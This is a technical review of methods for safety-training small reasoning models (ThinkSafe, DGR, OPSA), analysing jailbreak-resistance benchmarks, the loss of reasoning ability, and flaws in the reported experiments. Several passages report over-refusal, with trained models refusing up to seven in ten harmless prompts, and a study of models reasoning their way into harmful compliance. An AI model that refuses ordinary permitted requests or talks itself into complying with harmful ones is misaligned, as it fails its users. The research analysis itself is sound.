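The comparison with STAR-1 has a different problem, which is that the ThinkSafe retest found much less improvement than Wang, Tu and colleagues had reported. They found that their 7-billion-parameter student gave harmful responses to 12.4% of WildJailbreak prompts after training. In the retest, the same student trained on the same data gave harmful responses to 48.8%. Both teams measured about 50% before training, so the tests were probably about equally hard.

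The most likely cause is how the student was trained. Wang, Tu and colleagues updated all of its weights, while Lee and colleagues report using LoRA throughout at the same low learning rate of 1e-5. LoRA usually needs a higher rate. At a batch size of 8, five passes over STAR-1's thousand examples also give only 625 weight updates, while three passes over ThinkSafe's data give nearly 15,000. The training on STAR-1 may therefore have been too short to have much effect in this set-up.

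One of the paper's controls supports this explanation. SafePath, another baseline, trains a model to begin its trace on a harmful prompt with "Let's think about safety first" and leaves the rest of the trace alone. Qwen3-8B had a safety average of 20.7 after training on SafePath's original 400 examples, no better than the untrained model. When SafePath used ThinkSafe's full set of prompts, the average fell to 11.5, compared with 4.5 for ThinkSafe, so more data alone closed over half the gap. Training on the student's own refusals still worked better than training on a fixed opening line, but the main table makes the advantage look larger than it is.

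ThinkSafe reduced harmful responses least in R1-Distill-1.5B, which still gave them to 74.1% of StrongREJECT prompts, down from 82.1%. When instructed to refuse, the model had written acceptable responses to 87% of the harmful training prompts, but training on thousands of those refusals did little to make it refuse without the instruction.

Some of the reasoning gains are also doubtful, though the finding that reasoning did not fall much is firmer. Qwen3-8B's average rose by 2.3 points with ThinkSafe, but it rose with every method, including DirectRefusal. Most of the increase comes from GPQA, where the untrained model scored 50.7 and all the trained versions scored between 57.8 and 61.2. It is unlikely that all six methods taught the model graduate-level science, so the untrained score is probably too low. ThinkSafe barely changed the average on the other three tests. For R1-Distill-1.5B,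 most of the gain comes from AIME, which has only 30 problems. The team trained each student once and gives no error bars, so a difference of a point or two between methods means little.

A variant tested on Qwen3-0.6B improved both scores. On benign prompts, it trains the student to match the frozen copy's probabilities for every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the single token the copy generated. The safety average, where lower is better, fell from 29.7 to 26.4, and the reasoning average rose from 44.0 to 45.5, slightly above the untrained model's.

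The team also ran ThinkSafe on two larger models. The safety average (lower is safer) fell from 17.4 to 3.0 for Qwen3-14B and from 19.7 to 5.6 for Qwen3-32B, while reasoning scores changed by no more than half a point. Lee and colleagues conclude that self-generation's advantage over external supervision grows with student size. However, the only external teacher in these runs was SafeChain's, and ThinkSafe's lead over it was 27 points at 4 billion parameters, 30 at 14 billion and 26 at 32 billion. The method clearly works at these sizes, but it is doubtful that its advantage grows with size.

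### Removing the reasoning from the refusals

If small models can already refuse, they might not need to train on the reasoning before each refusal. To test this, Lee and colleagues deleted the traces from the harmful examples, left the benign examples complete, and trained the students again.

| Student | Safety average, with traces | Without | Reasoning average, with traces | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
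| R1-Distill-7B | 29.5 | 44.4 | – | – |
| R1-Distill-8B | 19.1 | 33.7 | 67.6 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | – | – | 77.2 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 29.6 | 27.0 | 44.0 | 42.0 |

(The paper describes the missing results only in charts; on Qwen3-4B, harmful responses also increased.)

Safety training without traces left R1-Distill-7B no safer than before, when its average was 43.7. Zhang, Loye and colleagues had found the same with empty traces.

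Qwen3-4B's average reasoning score fell by almost 20 points, even though the benign examples still contained full traces. Lee and colleagues suspect that having to think on some prompts but not others destabilises a model's reasoning, but note that the experiment does not isolate this cause.

Qwen3-0.6B is the exception, because removing the traces made it slightly safer, though it still lost two points of reasoning. The paper's appendix describes the damage to safety and reasoning as consistent across Qwen3, but this safety result contradicts that. Perhaps a model this small writes safety reasoning too poor to be worth learning from. The safety difference may also be chance, since it is under three points and comes from a single training run.

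The experiment shows that most students need some trace before the refusal. It doesn't show whether the content of the trace matters, because deleting the text also changes the format. A control could have replaced the safety reasoning with filler of the same length, or cut the trace down to its first sentence. Such a control would be useful because *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) concludes that models often settle early in the trace whether to refuse, and that current defences may mainly make models more likely to refuse instead of better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If so, a ThinkSafe student's safety may come from the first few words of its trace, while the rest keeps the format familiar.

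### What the student has to know already

ThinkSafe depends on the student being able to recognise harmful requests even when it complies with them. Lee and colleagues suggest that the student's tendency to follow instructions hides this ability.

The high share of steered responses that passed the guard is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the instruction tells the student that the prompt is harmful. A student that could not have recognized the harm itself might still refuse when told to. The test results are more convincing. After training, Qwen3-8B refused almost every StrongREJECT prompt without the instruction, while its refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose only from 0.4% to 1.2%. A model that had merely learned to refuse more would have refused more of the harmless prompts too, as the DirectRefusal model did, at 37.6%.

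*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), by another team, offers similar evidence. It examined models that had become less safe after training on harmless subjects such as mathematics and code. The models kept their knowledge of safety, but they had become more compliant and treated harmful requests as less harmful while they reasoned. When the researchers restored the sense of harm during the trace, the models refused again. ThinkSafe's instruction may work similarly, since it begins by declaring the prompt harmful. *R1-ACT* (2025) builds on the same idea with a fixed structure. Each training trace restates the problem, assesses whether it is harmful, and then sets out how to proceed. The method needs 1,000 examples, 100 of them benign.

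The wording of the instruction affects how well it brings out this knowledge. On Qwen3-0.6B, putting the instruction after the prompt worked about as well as putting it before. Another version asked the student to evaluate the prompt's risks and give a reasoned refusal, and a third asked it to examine the harmful intent behind the prompt and refuse. Both produced clearly less safe students, while reasoning stayed about the same. Lee and colleagues think the extra work weakened the push to refuse. Zhang, Loye and colleagues also found that blunt instructions worked best on DeepSeek-R1, so this weakness is not limited to tiny models. Still, the results suggest that a 0.6-billion-parameter student would struggle to write good traces from a long policy.

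Lee and colleagues accept that a base model without safety training may first need an external teacher or reinforcement learning with a safety reward. They say their students did not, because Qwen3 and the models behind the DeepSeek-R1-Distill series had all been through some earlier alignment. That is doubtful for some of the DeepSeek students, because DeepSeek built the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter ones on Qwen's mathematics models and the 8-billion-parameter one on the base version of Llama 3.1. After ThinkSafe, the two mathematics-based students were still among the three least safe of the seven, along with Qwen3-0.6B, which scored about the same as the larger of the two.

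The method has been tried only on single requests, and only with LoRA. The training data includes no cases where a user approaches a harmful goal over several turns or an agent meets a harmful instruction in the middle of a task. Lee and colleagues suggest repeating the process, with the partly trained student writing new traces under the same instruction, to keep the data close to the student as its weights change.

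## Distribution-Grounded Refinement: the student rewrites a teacher's traces

ThinkSafe avoids unfamiliar text by having the student write everything, which limits the reasoning to what a small model can produce. Distribution-Grounded Refinement (DGR), which Xie and colleagues published in February 2026, instead starts with safety traces written by other models or people. The student rewrites them in its own words and trains on the result. Xie and colleagues hypothesize that the safety tax comes from the difference between outside text and the student's own. In their tests, rewriting preserved much of the student's reasoning ability, but it may not have done so by reducing that difference.

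### What style mismatch consists of

Two traces can contain the same argument but differ in style. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) divide the tokens of a trace into capability tokens, which help solve the task, and style tokens, which set the tone and connect the steps ("wait", "but"). On one programming problem, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B began with "We need to solve a problem", while Qwen3-8B began with "Okay, let's see".

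Safety traces vary in several such ways. The examples below paraphrase traces from this section's datasets, except for the lengths, which come from *R1-ACT*.

| Feature | One style | Another style |
|---|---|---|
| Length | about 1,052 tokens per example (SafeChain) | about 171 tokens (R1-ACT) |
| Opening | Okay, so the user wants to get into a gun safe. | The request involves illegal access to a safe. |
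| Self-correction | Hmm, maybe it's their own safe. But I can't verify that. | One verdict, with no second thoughts |
| Layout | Continuous prose | Labelled parts, such as a decision and a response plan |
| Fixed phrases | A reason that fits the request | The same refusal sentence in every example |

Before training, Lee and colleagues measured how well the student predicted each dataset. For Qwen3-1.7B, ThinkSafe's data had a perplexity of 1.55 and STAR-1's had 7.35. This means the student gave ThinkSafe's tokens a typical probability of 0.65 and STAR-1's tokens 0.14.

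These figures reflect both mismatch and how varied the text is. If a source picks evenly among four openings and the student would do the same, the perplexity of the opening is 4 even though there is no mismatch. If another source always uses the same opening and the student gives it a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is also 4, but all of it comes from mismatch. Lee and colleagues do not report how much of STAR-1's 7.35 comes from mismatch and how much from variety.

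Some of a trace's perplexity comes from content the student is meant to learn, such as the policy rules in STAR-1's traces, so the lowest possible perplexity isn't always desirable.

A large experiment on mathematics supports this. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained five base models on traces by each of 11 teachers. With Qwen2.5-7B as the student, moderately unfamiliar text worked best. Of the six sets of traces they compare in detail, Magistral-Small's were the least surprising to the student, with an average negative log-probability of 0.55 per token, and training on them gave a score of 47.6. Qwen3-8B's traces were slightly more surprising, at 0.65, but gave a score of 52.0. GPT-OSS-20B's were the most surprising, at 1.36, and gave the worst score, 42.7. However, these students were still learning to reason, whereas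 a safety trainer wants to preserve an ability the student already has.

### How the student rewrites the data

The idea behind DGR comes from self-distillation fine-tuning, which Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) developed for ordinary chat models in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. Their model reads a task and a reference answer, rewrites the answer in its own words, and trains on the rewrite. If a rewritten mathematics solution reaches a different final answer, the original stays in the data.

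The reverse problem is that training on a harmless task can damage safety. Llama-2-7b-chat resisted 88.9% of jailbreak attempts before training on school mathematics. It resisted 54.8% after training on the original solutions and 65.6% after training on solutions it had rewritten itself. Its mathematics score rose from 29.4 to 31.9 with the original solutions and to 34.4 with the rewritten ones.

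DGR applies the same idea to safety data.

1. The student reads an existing safety trace and expresses the reasoning in its own words.
2. In a separate prompt, it does the same for the answer.
3. One filter rejects any output longer than 5,000 tokens, because the student sometimes keeps reasoning and never finishes.
4. Another filter searches for phrases such as "rephrase", "here's a rewrite" and "express this refusal", which suggest that the student is commenting on its instructions.
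5. If a rewritten trace or answer fails either check, the original takes its place.
6. The student trains on the resulting dataset by supervised fine-tuning.

With t and a for the original trace and answer, f for the student, and p for the two rewriting instructions, the new text is

$$\tilde{t} \sim f(\cdot \mid p_t, t), \qquad \tilde{a} \sim f(\cdot \mid p_a, a)$$

Neither expression includes the user's request x. The 2024 method gave the model the task along with the answer to rewrite, but DGR gives the student only the old trace or the old answer. The student therefore produces the text it would produce when asked to paraphrase, which may differ from what it would produce when reasoning about the request.

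Neither filter checks safety, so a rewrite that turned a refusal into help would still pass. The instructions for STAR-1 do tell the student to keep the same decision, and the high safety scores after training suggest that such changes were rare.

### Results on s1.1-7B

Most of the experiments use s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model in the original safety tax experiment. Xie and colleagues trained all of its weights for five passes over each of three datasets, once with the original text and once with the rewritten text. Two of the datasets are STAR-1 and DirectRefusal, which puts the same short sentence before every refusal.

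The third is R1-ACT, which assembles each trace from several outside sources. For a harmful request, the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model used for SafeChain writes the first sentence, which restates the problem. GPT-4o then adds a sentence that begins "I think this instruction is" and explains the harm. The trace ends with a fixed sentence, and the answer is left empty. For a harmless request, GPT-4o explains why the request is acceptable, and the DeepSeek model writes the remaining reasoning and a full answer.

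The reasoning column in the table averages scores on GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro. The safety column averages the percentages of safe responses on JBB-Behaviors, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak. The last column gives the percentage of harmful answers on BeaverTails, measured with a different classifier. Each pair shows plain training first and training on rewritten data second.

| Training data | Reasoning | Safe responses | BeaverTails, harmful |
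|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 38.3 | 55.1 |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 / 48.7 | 99.5 / 96.3 | 1.2 / 1.9 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 / 44.1 | 98.4 / 98.1 | 17.1 / 4.8 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 / 42.3 | 98.4 / 98.4 | 40.0 / 39.9 |

Rewriting recovered 30.2 of the 39.3 points lost with DirectRefusal and 21.2 of the 36.7 lost with R1-ACT. The paper's abstract reports both gains but omits the one on STAR-1, where rewriting recovered just 3.4 of 17.1 points. STAR-1 is the only one of the three whose traces a large reasoning model wrote in full.

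The reasoning average also has a problem, because it includes MMLU-Pro scores below chance. Most MMLU-Pro questions offer ten options, so guessing would get about 10% right, but the student scored 4.3% after plain training on R1-ACT and 7.6% after training on rewritten STAR-1 data. It must often have failed to give a usable answer, perhaps because it refused, ran out of tokens or left the answer empty, as R1-ACT's harmful examples teach it to do. Without MMLU-Pro, the gain from rewriting STAR-1 rises to 5.7 points, which is still modest.

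Empty answers could also explain R1-ACT's strange result on BeaverTails. One classifier rated 40% of the answers there harmful, although Llama Guard had rated nearly all responses on the other tests safe. When an answer is empty, a classifier has little to assess except the harmful question.

The rewritten DirectRefusal data was somewhat less effective against disguised requests. On WildJailbreak, 98.8% of responses were safe after training on the original text and 91.2% after training on the rewritten text. The team repeated this comparison on s1.1-32B, with AIME 2024 in place of MMLU-Pro. The reasoning average fell from 68.4 to 47.0 with the original text and to 60.1 with the rewritten text, while the share of safe responses on WildJailbreak was 91.6% with the original and 82.0% with the rewrite. So rewriting may have preserved part of the models' reasoning ability only by weakening their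 refusals.

### Ten examples are enough to trigger refusals

Xie and colleagues also trained s1.1-7B on only ten examples from each original dataset. The table also shows over-refusal on XSTest. All figures are percentages.

| Training data | Safe responses, 10 examples | Safe responses, full set | Over-refusal, 10 examples | Over-refusal, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 38.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
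| DirectRefusal | 89.3 | 99.5 | 48.2 | 50.2 |
| STAR-1 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 69.8 | 50.8 |
| R1-ACT | 88.4 | 98.4 | 56.2 | 18.8 |

Training the student on ten examples from STAR-1 made it about as safe as training it on all 1,000. Ten examples are too few to teach a model what is dangerous about weapons, fraud and self-harm, so the team concludes that training mainly activates knowledge the model already has. *R1-ACT* reaches the same conclusion from different evidence. When asked directly whether 100 WildJailbreak prompts were harmful, R1-distilled models did about as well as ordinary chat models that had been through safety training. Without any training, adding an instruction to judge the request before responding lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 80.2% to 54.6%.

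After training on the ten STAR-1 examples, the student refused seven in ten harmless prompts that it had answered before. This over-refusal suggests that it had learned to refuse without using any knowledge it had to separate harmful requests from ones that merely sound harmful. Training on the full R1-ACT dataset caused less over-refusal, probably because that dataset includes 100 harmless requests, while the ten-example sample had none.

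The team reports no reasoning scores for the ten-example models, so it is unclear whether such light training would avoid the safety tax. It also reports no XSTest results for the rewritten datasets. A rewritten dataset of refusals still consists of refusals, so there is no obvious reason why it would reduce over-refusal.

### Does closeness to the student explain the gain?

To test the hypothesis, Xie and colleagues ran two dose experiments on DirectRefusal, following the design of the 2024 self-distillation study. In the first, they increased the number of original examples from 100 to 600, and reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. In the second, they kept the total at 600 and increased the share of rewritten examples from none to all, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%.

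The last run of the first experiment and the first run of the second both use 600 examples with no rewriting, so they should score about the same, but they differ by 12.6 points. The paper does not explain why. The figures appear to be for MATH500, where the full dataset gave 10.2% without rewriting and 65.6% with it. The gap would then be 63 of 500 problems, which is too many to attribute to chance on the test. Perhaps the two runs used different samples of the data or different random seeds.

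Whatever the cause, the gap indicates how much results can vary between runs. The rise from 29.0 to 66.4 is much larger than this gap, so rewriting very probably helps on DirectRefusal. The 3.4-point gain on STAR-1 is far less certain because it comes from one run with each version of the data. Even changing "This is" to "Below is" in the rewriting prompt lowered the DirectRefusal model's MATH500 score from 65.6 to 58.2.

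The first experiment adds more original examples, which trains the model for longer but doesn't change how mismatched each example is, so it mostly shows that more of this training does more damage. The second is a better test because it keeps the amount of data fixed.

In both, the team measured "distribution shift" by comparing the trained model's answers to MATH500 problems with the original model's. One measure, the average similarity of sentence embeddings, recovered to 0.802 when all the data was rewritten. But this measures how far the model moved during training, while the hypothesis is about how far the training text was from the model beforehand. The original model solved 81.4% of these problems, so a model that has stopped solving them will write different answers, and similarity would fall along with accuracy whatever caused the damage. A direct test would calculate the perplexity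 of the original and rewritten datasets under the untrained student, as Lee and colleagues did for their own datasets.

STAR-1 poses another problem for the hypothesis. The group that released the s1.1 series, simplescaling, presumably trained s1.1-7B on traces by DeepSeek-R1, since it trained the 32-billion-parameter model on such traces and *s1.1 3B* on the same kind of data. STAR-1's traces also come from DeepSeek-R1, so they would have been fairly familiar to the student from the start, which would explain why rewriting them helped so little. But if they were familiar, mismatch can't explain why the student lost 17 points after training on the original traces.

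The published samples suggest that rewriting sometimes takes a trace further from the student's usual style. In the gun safe example, DeepSeek-R1's trace begins "Okay, so the user is asking" and continues with a "Hmm". Huang and colleagues printed a trace by s1.1-32B that opens in almost the same way. The rewritten version reads more like a memo, with the labels "Safety Decision" and "Response Plan". This is consistent with the student treating the task as a paraphrase and producing the polished prose of a final answer. One sample is weak evidence, but it is a reason to measure the mismatch rather than assume that anything the student writes is close to its normal reasoning.

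The large gain on DirectRefusal has at least two other possible explanations. One is that the model trained on the original data refuses to do mathematics. Xie and colleagues observed that their trained models kept repeating refusal sentences on XSTest, and they use this to explain the low word overlap in the dose experiments, which was measured on mathematics problems. If this explanation is right, some of the lost accuracy is over-refusal, and the model may still be able to solve the problems. Counting the refusals among the wrong answers would settle this.

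The other explanation is that the rewrites are more varied. Five passes over DirectRefusal's 1,000 examples show the student the same sentence 5,000 times. That sentence fits any request, so the student can learn to write it without using the request. The rewritten trace in the published sample is still one short sentence, "For safety, I must not answer this question", so extra length is unlikely to be what helped. But if the student samples its rewrites at random, it will replace the one repeated sentence with many different ones. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a rewriting model both to match the student's usual style and to produce diverse rewrites.

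An experiment could separate the effects of familiarity and variety by having an unrelated model of similar size rewrite the same traces with the same prompt. If those rewrites preserved reasoning equally well, the benefit would not depend on the student's own style. Xie and colleagues did not include this control.

Very short traces may also lead models to stop writing valid reasoning. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes this happening after training on data without traces. In its chemistry experiment, ordinary fine-tuning eliminated valid reasoning on the task, while leaving some tokens out of the loss preserved much of it. Adding traces by GPT-5-mini did not reliably fix the problem. After training on them, Olmo-3-7B produced valid reasoning on only 22% of GSM8K problems.

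### An odd result with QLoRA

A further comparison used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen weights in four bits each. In the paper's best result, s1.1-7B trained this way on rewritten DirectRefusal data gave safe responses to 98.7% of harmful prompts. Its reasoning average was 59.2, slightly above the 57.8 it scored before this training. Full fine-tuning on the same kind of data had left the average about ten points lower, at 48.7.

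The plain QLoRA results are hard to believe, however. The scores on JBB-Behaviors, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak are 28.0, 38.0 and 48.8, identical to the untrained model's. The GSM8K and MMLU-Pro scores also match to the decimal, even though MMLU-Pro has more than 12,000 questions. Only the GPQA, MATH500 and BeaverTails scores differ. Either the training had almost no effect or some of the untrained model's scores ended up in the wrong row.

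It would be surprising if the training had almost no effect, because *R1-ACT* used nearly the same QLoRA settings successfully. In one of its experiments, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek student trained on refusals without the structured reasoning, much as in DirectRefusal, went from complying with 79% of harmful requests to about 3%. Its average reasoning score fell from 72.6 to 55.8. The QLoRA comparison in the DGR paper is therefore poor evidence that rewriting is necessary for safety.

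The same experiments in *R1-ACT* also complicate the mismatch hypothesis. Adding the structured reasoning raised the 7-billion-parameter student's average back to 69.8, even though outside models had written it. With the harmless examples included as well, the average was 69.5, a loss of only 3.1 points. s1.1-7B lost 36.7 points when Xie and colleagues trained it on the same dataset. The students, tests and training settings differed, with a learning rate five times as high in the DGR experiment, so the loss from training on outside text evidently isn't fixed.

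### Evidence from other tasks

Research on programming more strongly supports the idea that style matters. Huang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on traces by GPT-OSS-120B, and its score on one version of LiveCodeBench fell from 55.1 to 41.3. They then had the two models write each trace together. The student wrote the connecting phrases, the teacher wrote the parts that solve the problem, and small classifiers decided when to switch between them. Training on these mixed traces raised the score to 62.9.

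One of their baselines, which closely resembles rewriting, shows that training on student-written text can still harm the student. The teacher wrote a reference answer, and the student then wrote a full trace and answer based on it. Training on this text lowered the student's LiveCodeBench score to 51.5 and its AIME 2024 score from 76.7 to 72.0. Training on the teacher's own text left the AIME score at 76.9.

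*Weasel* (2026), which studies agents that operate websites, found that training on another model's traces could make an agent worse. It therefore keeps the expert's action and replaces only the reasoning. The student is given the action and writes a rationale that leads to that action.

*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) trains a separate model to write the reasoning. This generator learns from 10,000 conversations with Qwen3.8-Max to reconstruct a trace from the conversation and the final answer. A second model, the critic, learns to distinguish real Qwen traces from generated ones, and the two then train against each other for five rounds. The generator then takes an answer from another company's stronger model and writes a trace in Qwen's style that ends at that answer. The critic picks the best of four attempts.

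Wang fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B-Base on 5,000 coding examples with answers by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. One version of the data had Fable 5's own traces, and another had generated Qwen-style traces. The questions and answers were the same in both. The scores below are percentages of programming problems solved at the end of training.

| Traces | Answers | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | 64.6 | 52.4 |
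| Generated, Qwen style | Fable 5 | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | 47.0 | 24.6 |

The generated traces led by 3.7 points on HumanEval+ and 7.1 points on MBPP+. The MBPP+ result is more convincing because the lead held at all five checkpoints. On HumanEval+, the model with Fable 5's traces fell from 66.5 to 33.5 and then recovered to 64.6 as training continued, so the final lead from a single run is weak evidence.

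The bottom row shows that a familiar style isn't enough. The student learned much less from those traces, even though they are genuine Qwen text. The answers changed too, and Wang thinks a weaker teacher and repeated distillation partly explain the result. Wang also acknowledges that the main comparison does not separate style from the other differences between the two sets of traces. For instance, the generator always has the final answer, so it may write a more direct derivation than Fable 5, which was still working out the answer.

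## OPSA: training on the student's live output

Most of the methods so far fix their training text before training starts, so even a student that wrote the text itself, as in ThinkSafe, ends up imitating an earlier version of itself. Lee and colleagues concede that their data becomes "increasingly off-policy". Fu, Yu and colleagues argue in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* that this mismatch is a second cause of the safety tax, separate from who wrote the traces. In their method, OPSA, the student writes new responses throughout training.

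Even if the student didn't change during training, fixed traces could still lack the unsafe openings it might produce. ThinkSafe's refusals all begin the way the model begins when instructed to refuse. Without that instruction, the student might open its trace about the neighbour's dog with "They want it to sleep, so something mild could work". No training example continues from an opening like that, so the student isn't trained to get from one to a refusal. STAR-S adds unsafe openings to its data by hand, while OPSA gets them from the student's own output, so they change as the student improves.

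### One step of training

1. The student reads a SafeChain prompt with no instruction and writes a trace and an answer.
2. A frozen copy of the original student, the teacher, reads the same prompt with an instruction in front, followed by the student's text. At each position it gives a probability for every possible next token. It writes nothing itself.
3. The trainer adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's at every position.
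4. The updated student responds to the next batch of prompts.

The instruction depends on the prompt's label. For a harmful prompt, it includes the sentence "Your only allowed action is to refuse" and rules out safer versions, academic discussion and partial help. For a harmless prompt, it requires a complete answer with no refusal or disclaimer. No guard filters the student's responses, because unsafe ones are useful for training, since the teacher's probabilities show where they should have changed direction.

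Write f_θ for the student, f₀ for the frozen copy, c for the instruction and y for the student's response to prompt x. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim f_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_{t} D\big(f_0(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t}),\;f_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

where y with the subscript <t is the text before position t, and D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The paper's formula uses KL(teacher‖student) for D, but the main runs average it with KL(student‖teacher).

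Suppose the student has written "They want to put something in its food." and there are three possible next tokens (the probabilities are invented).

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Teacher minus student |
|---|---|---|---|
| So | 0.70 | 0.10 | −0.60 |
| Wait | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| But | 0.10 | 0.60 | +0.50 |

KL(teacher‖student) is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.7) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.1), or about 1.00. KL(student‖teacher) is about 1.10, so this position adds their average, 1.05, to the loss. For the first KL term, the last column also gives the direction of the update: training makes "So" less likely and the other two tokens more likely. Supervised fine-tuning on a trace with "But" in this position would make "Wait" less likely too, even though the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does.

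OPSA's loss is zero where teacher and student agree, so it doesn't change the student there. If both choose evenly among four openings, for example, supervised fine-tuning on one of those openings still has a loss of ln 4, or 1.39, and pushes the student towards it.

### Choosing the instruction

On-policy self-distillation, the general technique behind OPSA, began with tasks such as mathematics, where the teacher reads a worked solution and so has a real advantage over the student. A safety instruction gives no such guarantee, because the frozen copy may read it and comply with the harmful request anyway. Fu and colleagues therefore measure each instruction's teacher flip rate before training:

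$$\mathrm{TFR}(c)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{response to } x_i \text{ unsafe without } c \text{, but safe with } c\big]$$

If a model answers 300 of 400 harmful requests unsafely, and an instruction makes 240 of those answers safe, its flip rate is 60%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote 30 candidate instructions that varied in strictness, length and the kind of reason they gave. The team tested them on HarmBench requests, with Llama Guard as the judge, and then trained students with three of the instructions. Each cell below gives the flip rate, the trained student's safety score (higher is better) and the share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts the student refused, all as percentages.

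| Instruction | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | R1-Distill-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general sentence | 11.0 / 64.2 / 0.3 | 19.0 / 78.6 / 0.0 | 9.0 / 61.0 / 4.1 |
| Firm, bans information in any framing | 71.3 / 81.9 / 24.8 | 58.0 / 87.3 / 8.8 | 35.0 / 70.5 / 16.6 |
| Strictest, used in the main runs | 77.5 / 84.4 / 23.5 | 66.3 / 88.4 / 19.0 | 54.3 / 73.0 / 16.5 |

The paper reports a perfect rank correlation between flip rate and harmfulness after training, but with only three instructions per model, this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Three items have only six possible orders, so one model would give a perfect ranking by chance one time in six. The three models are also not independent tests, because they share the same instructions. The flip rate does separate a weak instruction from a strong one, but it is not yet clear whether it can pick the best of several strong ones.

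The paper also says that over-refusal did not rise with the flip rate, but its appendix contradicts this. On Qwen3-0.6B, refusals of harmless WildJailbreak prompts rose from 0.3% with the weakest instruction to about 24% with the other two. The flip rate covers only harmful requests, so it doesn't measure this increase.

R1-Distill-1.5B gave harmful responses to 88% of HarmBench prompts before training. Its teacher had a flip rate of 54%, so it must still have complied with roughly a third of the prompts. This may be why the student stayed the least safe of the five in the main comparison.

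### The safety signal comes early

To see where the instruction makes a difference, Fu and colleagues compared the teacher's probabilities with the student's at each position in 500 responses by the untrained Qwen3-0.6B to harmful prompts. The gap was largest in the first ten tokens and had shrunk by about the thirtieth. It was also large at particular tokens, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly", and at formatting marks that begin a structured answer. Supervised fine-tuning gives these tokens no special weight, and a ThinkSafe student still differed from the teacher at many of them. The OPSA student differed less, but this was almost guaranteed because OPSA trains the student to reduce this same gap with the same teacher.

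A later experiment offers better evidence. In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B by on-policy self-distillation on responses cut off at different lengths. Training on only the first 32 tokens raised the average share of safe responses on four tests from 54.4% to 80.3%. Training on up to 4,096 tokens raised it only slightly more, to 83.5%.

The teacher becomes less useful as the student's text gets longer. Liu and colleagues had the teacher take over after the student had written a certain number of tokens, then checked whether the completed response was safe. Early in training, the share of safe responses fell sharply as the student's opening got longer. After several hundred tokens of compliance, the teacher tends to keep complying regardless of its instructions, and the student also learns from the teacher's probabilities for those later tokens.

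Much of the signal is also unrelated to safety. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the total KL divergence, but more than half of the divergence within that 8% came from function words, rewordings that did not affect the decision, and places where both models preferred the same token with different confidence. So the teacher's and student's styles can differ even when their weights are identical, because the instruction changes how the teacher writes.

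EOPSA responds to both problems. It starts with short responses, lengthens them once the teacher can reliably rescue them, and trains only on tokens where the teacher turns towards refusal or starts to consider risk. Training on about 2% of tokens gave an average safe rate of 80.4% when the tokens were chosen at random, 85.3% when they were those with the highest KL, and 90.0% when they were safety-related. GPT-4o helped compile the lists of safety-related words, so this version uses some outside judgement.

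### Five models under full fine-tuning

The main comparison covers five students, trained on SafeChain's prompts for three passes with all weights updated. SafeChain's responses come from the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, ThinkSafe's from the student before training, and OPSA's from the student during training. Each cell gives the safety score, then the reasoning average, and higher is better for both. The safety score is 100 minus the mean of three harmful-response rates and two over-refusal rates. The reasoning average covers GSM8K, MATH500, GPQA and the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP.

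| Student | Untrained | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.8 / 51.7 | 71.0 / 39.0 | 82.7 / 44.3 | 88.2 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.4 / 71.4 | 75.2 / 66.3 | 89.9 / 67.8 | 92.9 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.3 / 84.0 | 79.3 / 84.3 | 96.1 / 83.3 | 96.4 / 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 55.8 / 61.2 | 68.3 / 59.8 | 69.2 / 57.6 | 78.1 / 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 67.0 / 73.0 | 78.9 / 69.5 | 90.8 / 71.1 | 93.1 / 71.8 |

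OPSA beat ThinkSafe on both scores for every student, by an average of 4.00 points for safety and 3.04 for reasoning. The safety gain was largest on the two weakest students and only 0.3 points on Qwen3-8B. With a tenth of the training data, OPSA still led on safety by 8.3 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 5.5 on R1-Distill-1.5B.

The evidence for the reasoning gain is weaker. More than half of the gain comes from HumanEval, where OPSA led by 8.7 points on average. Without that test, it falls to about 1.6 points. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and each student attempted each problem once. The team also capped responses at 4,096 tokens, so a model that reasons more briefly may score higher just by finishing more often. OPSA reduces the safety tax but doesn't eliminate it, since all five OPSA students did worse on GSM8K and MATH500 than before training. The losses were small for the larger models,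 but Qwen3-0.6B's MATH500 score dropped from 75.7 to 64.1.

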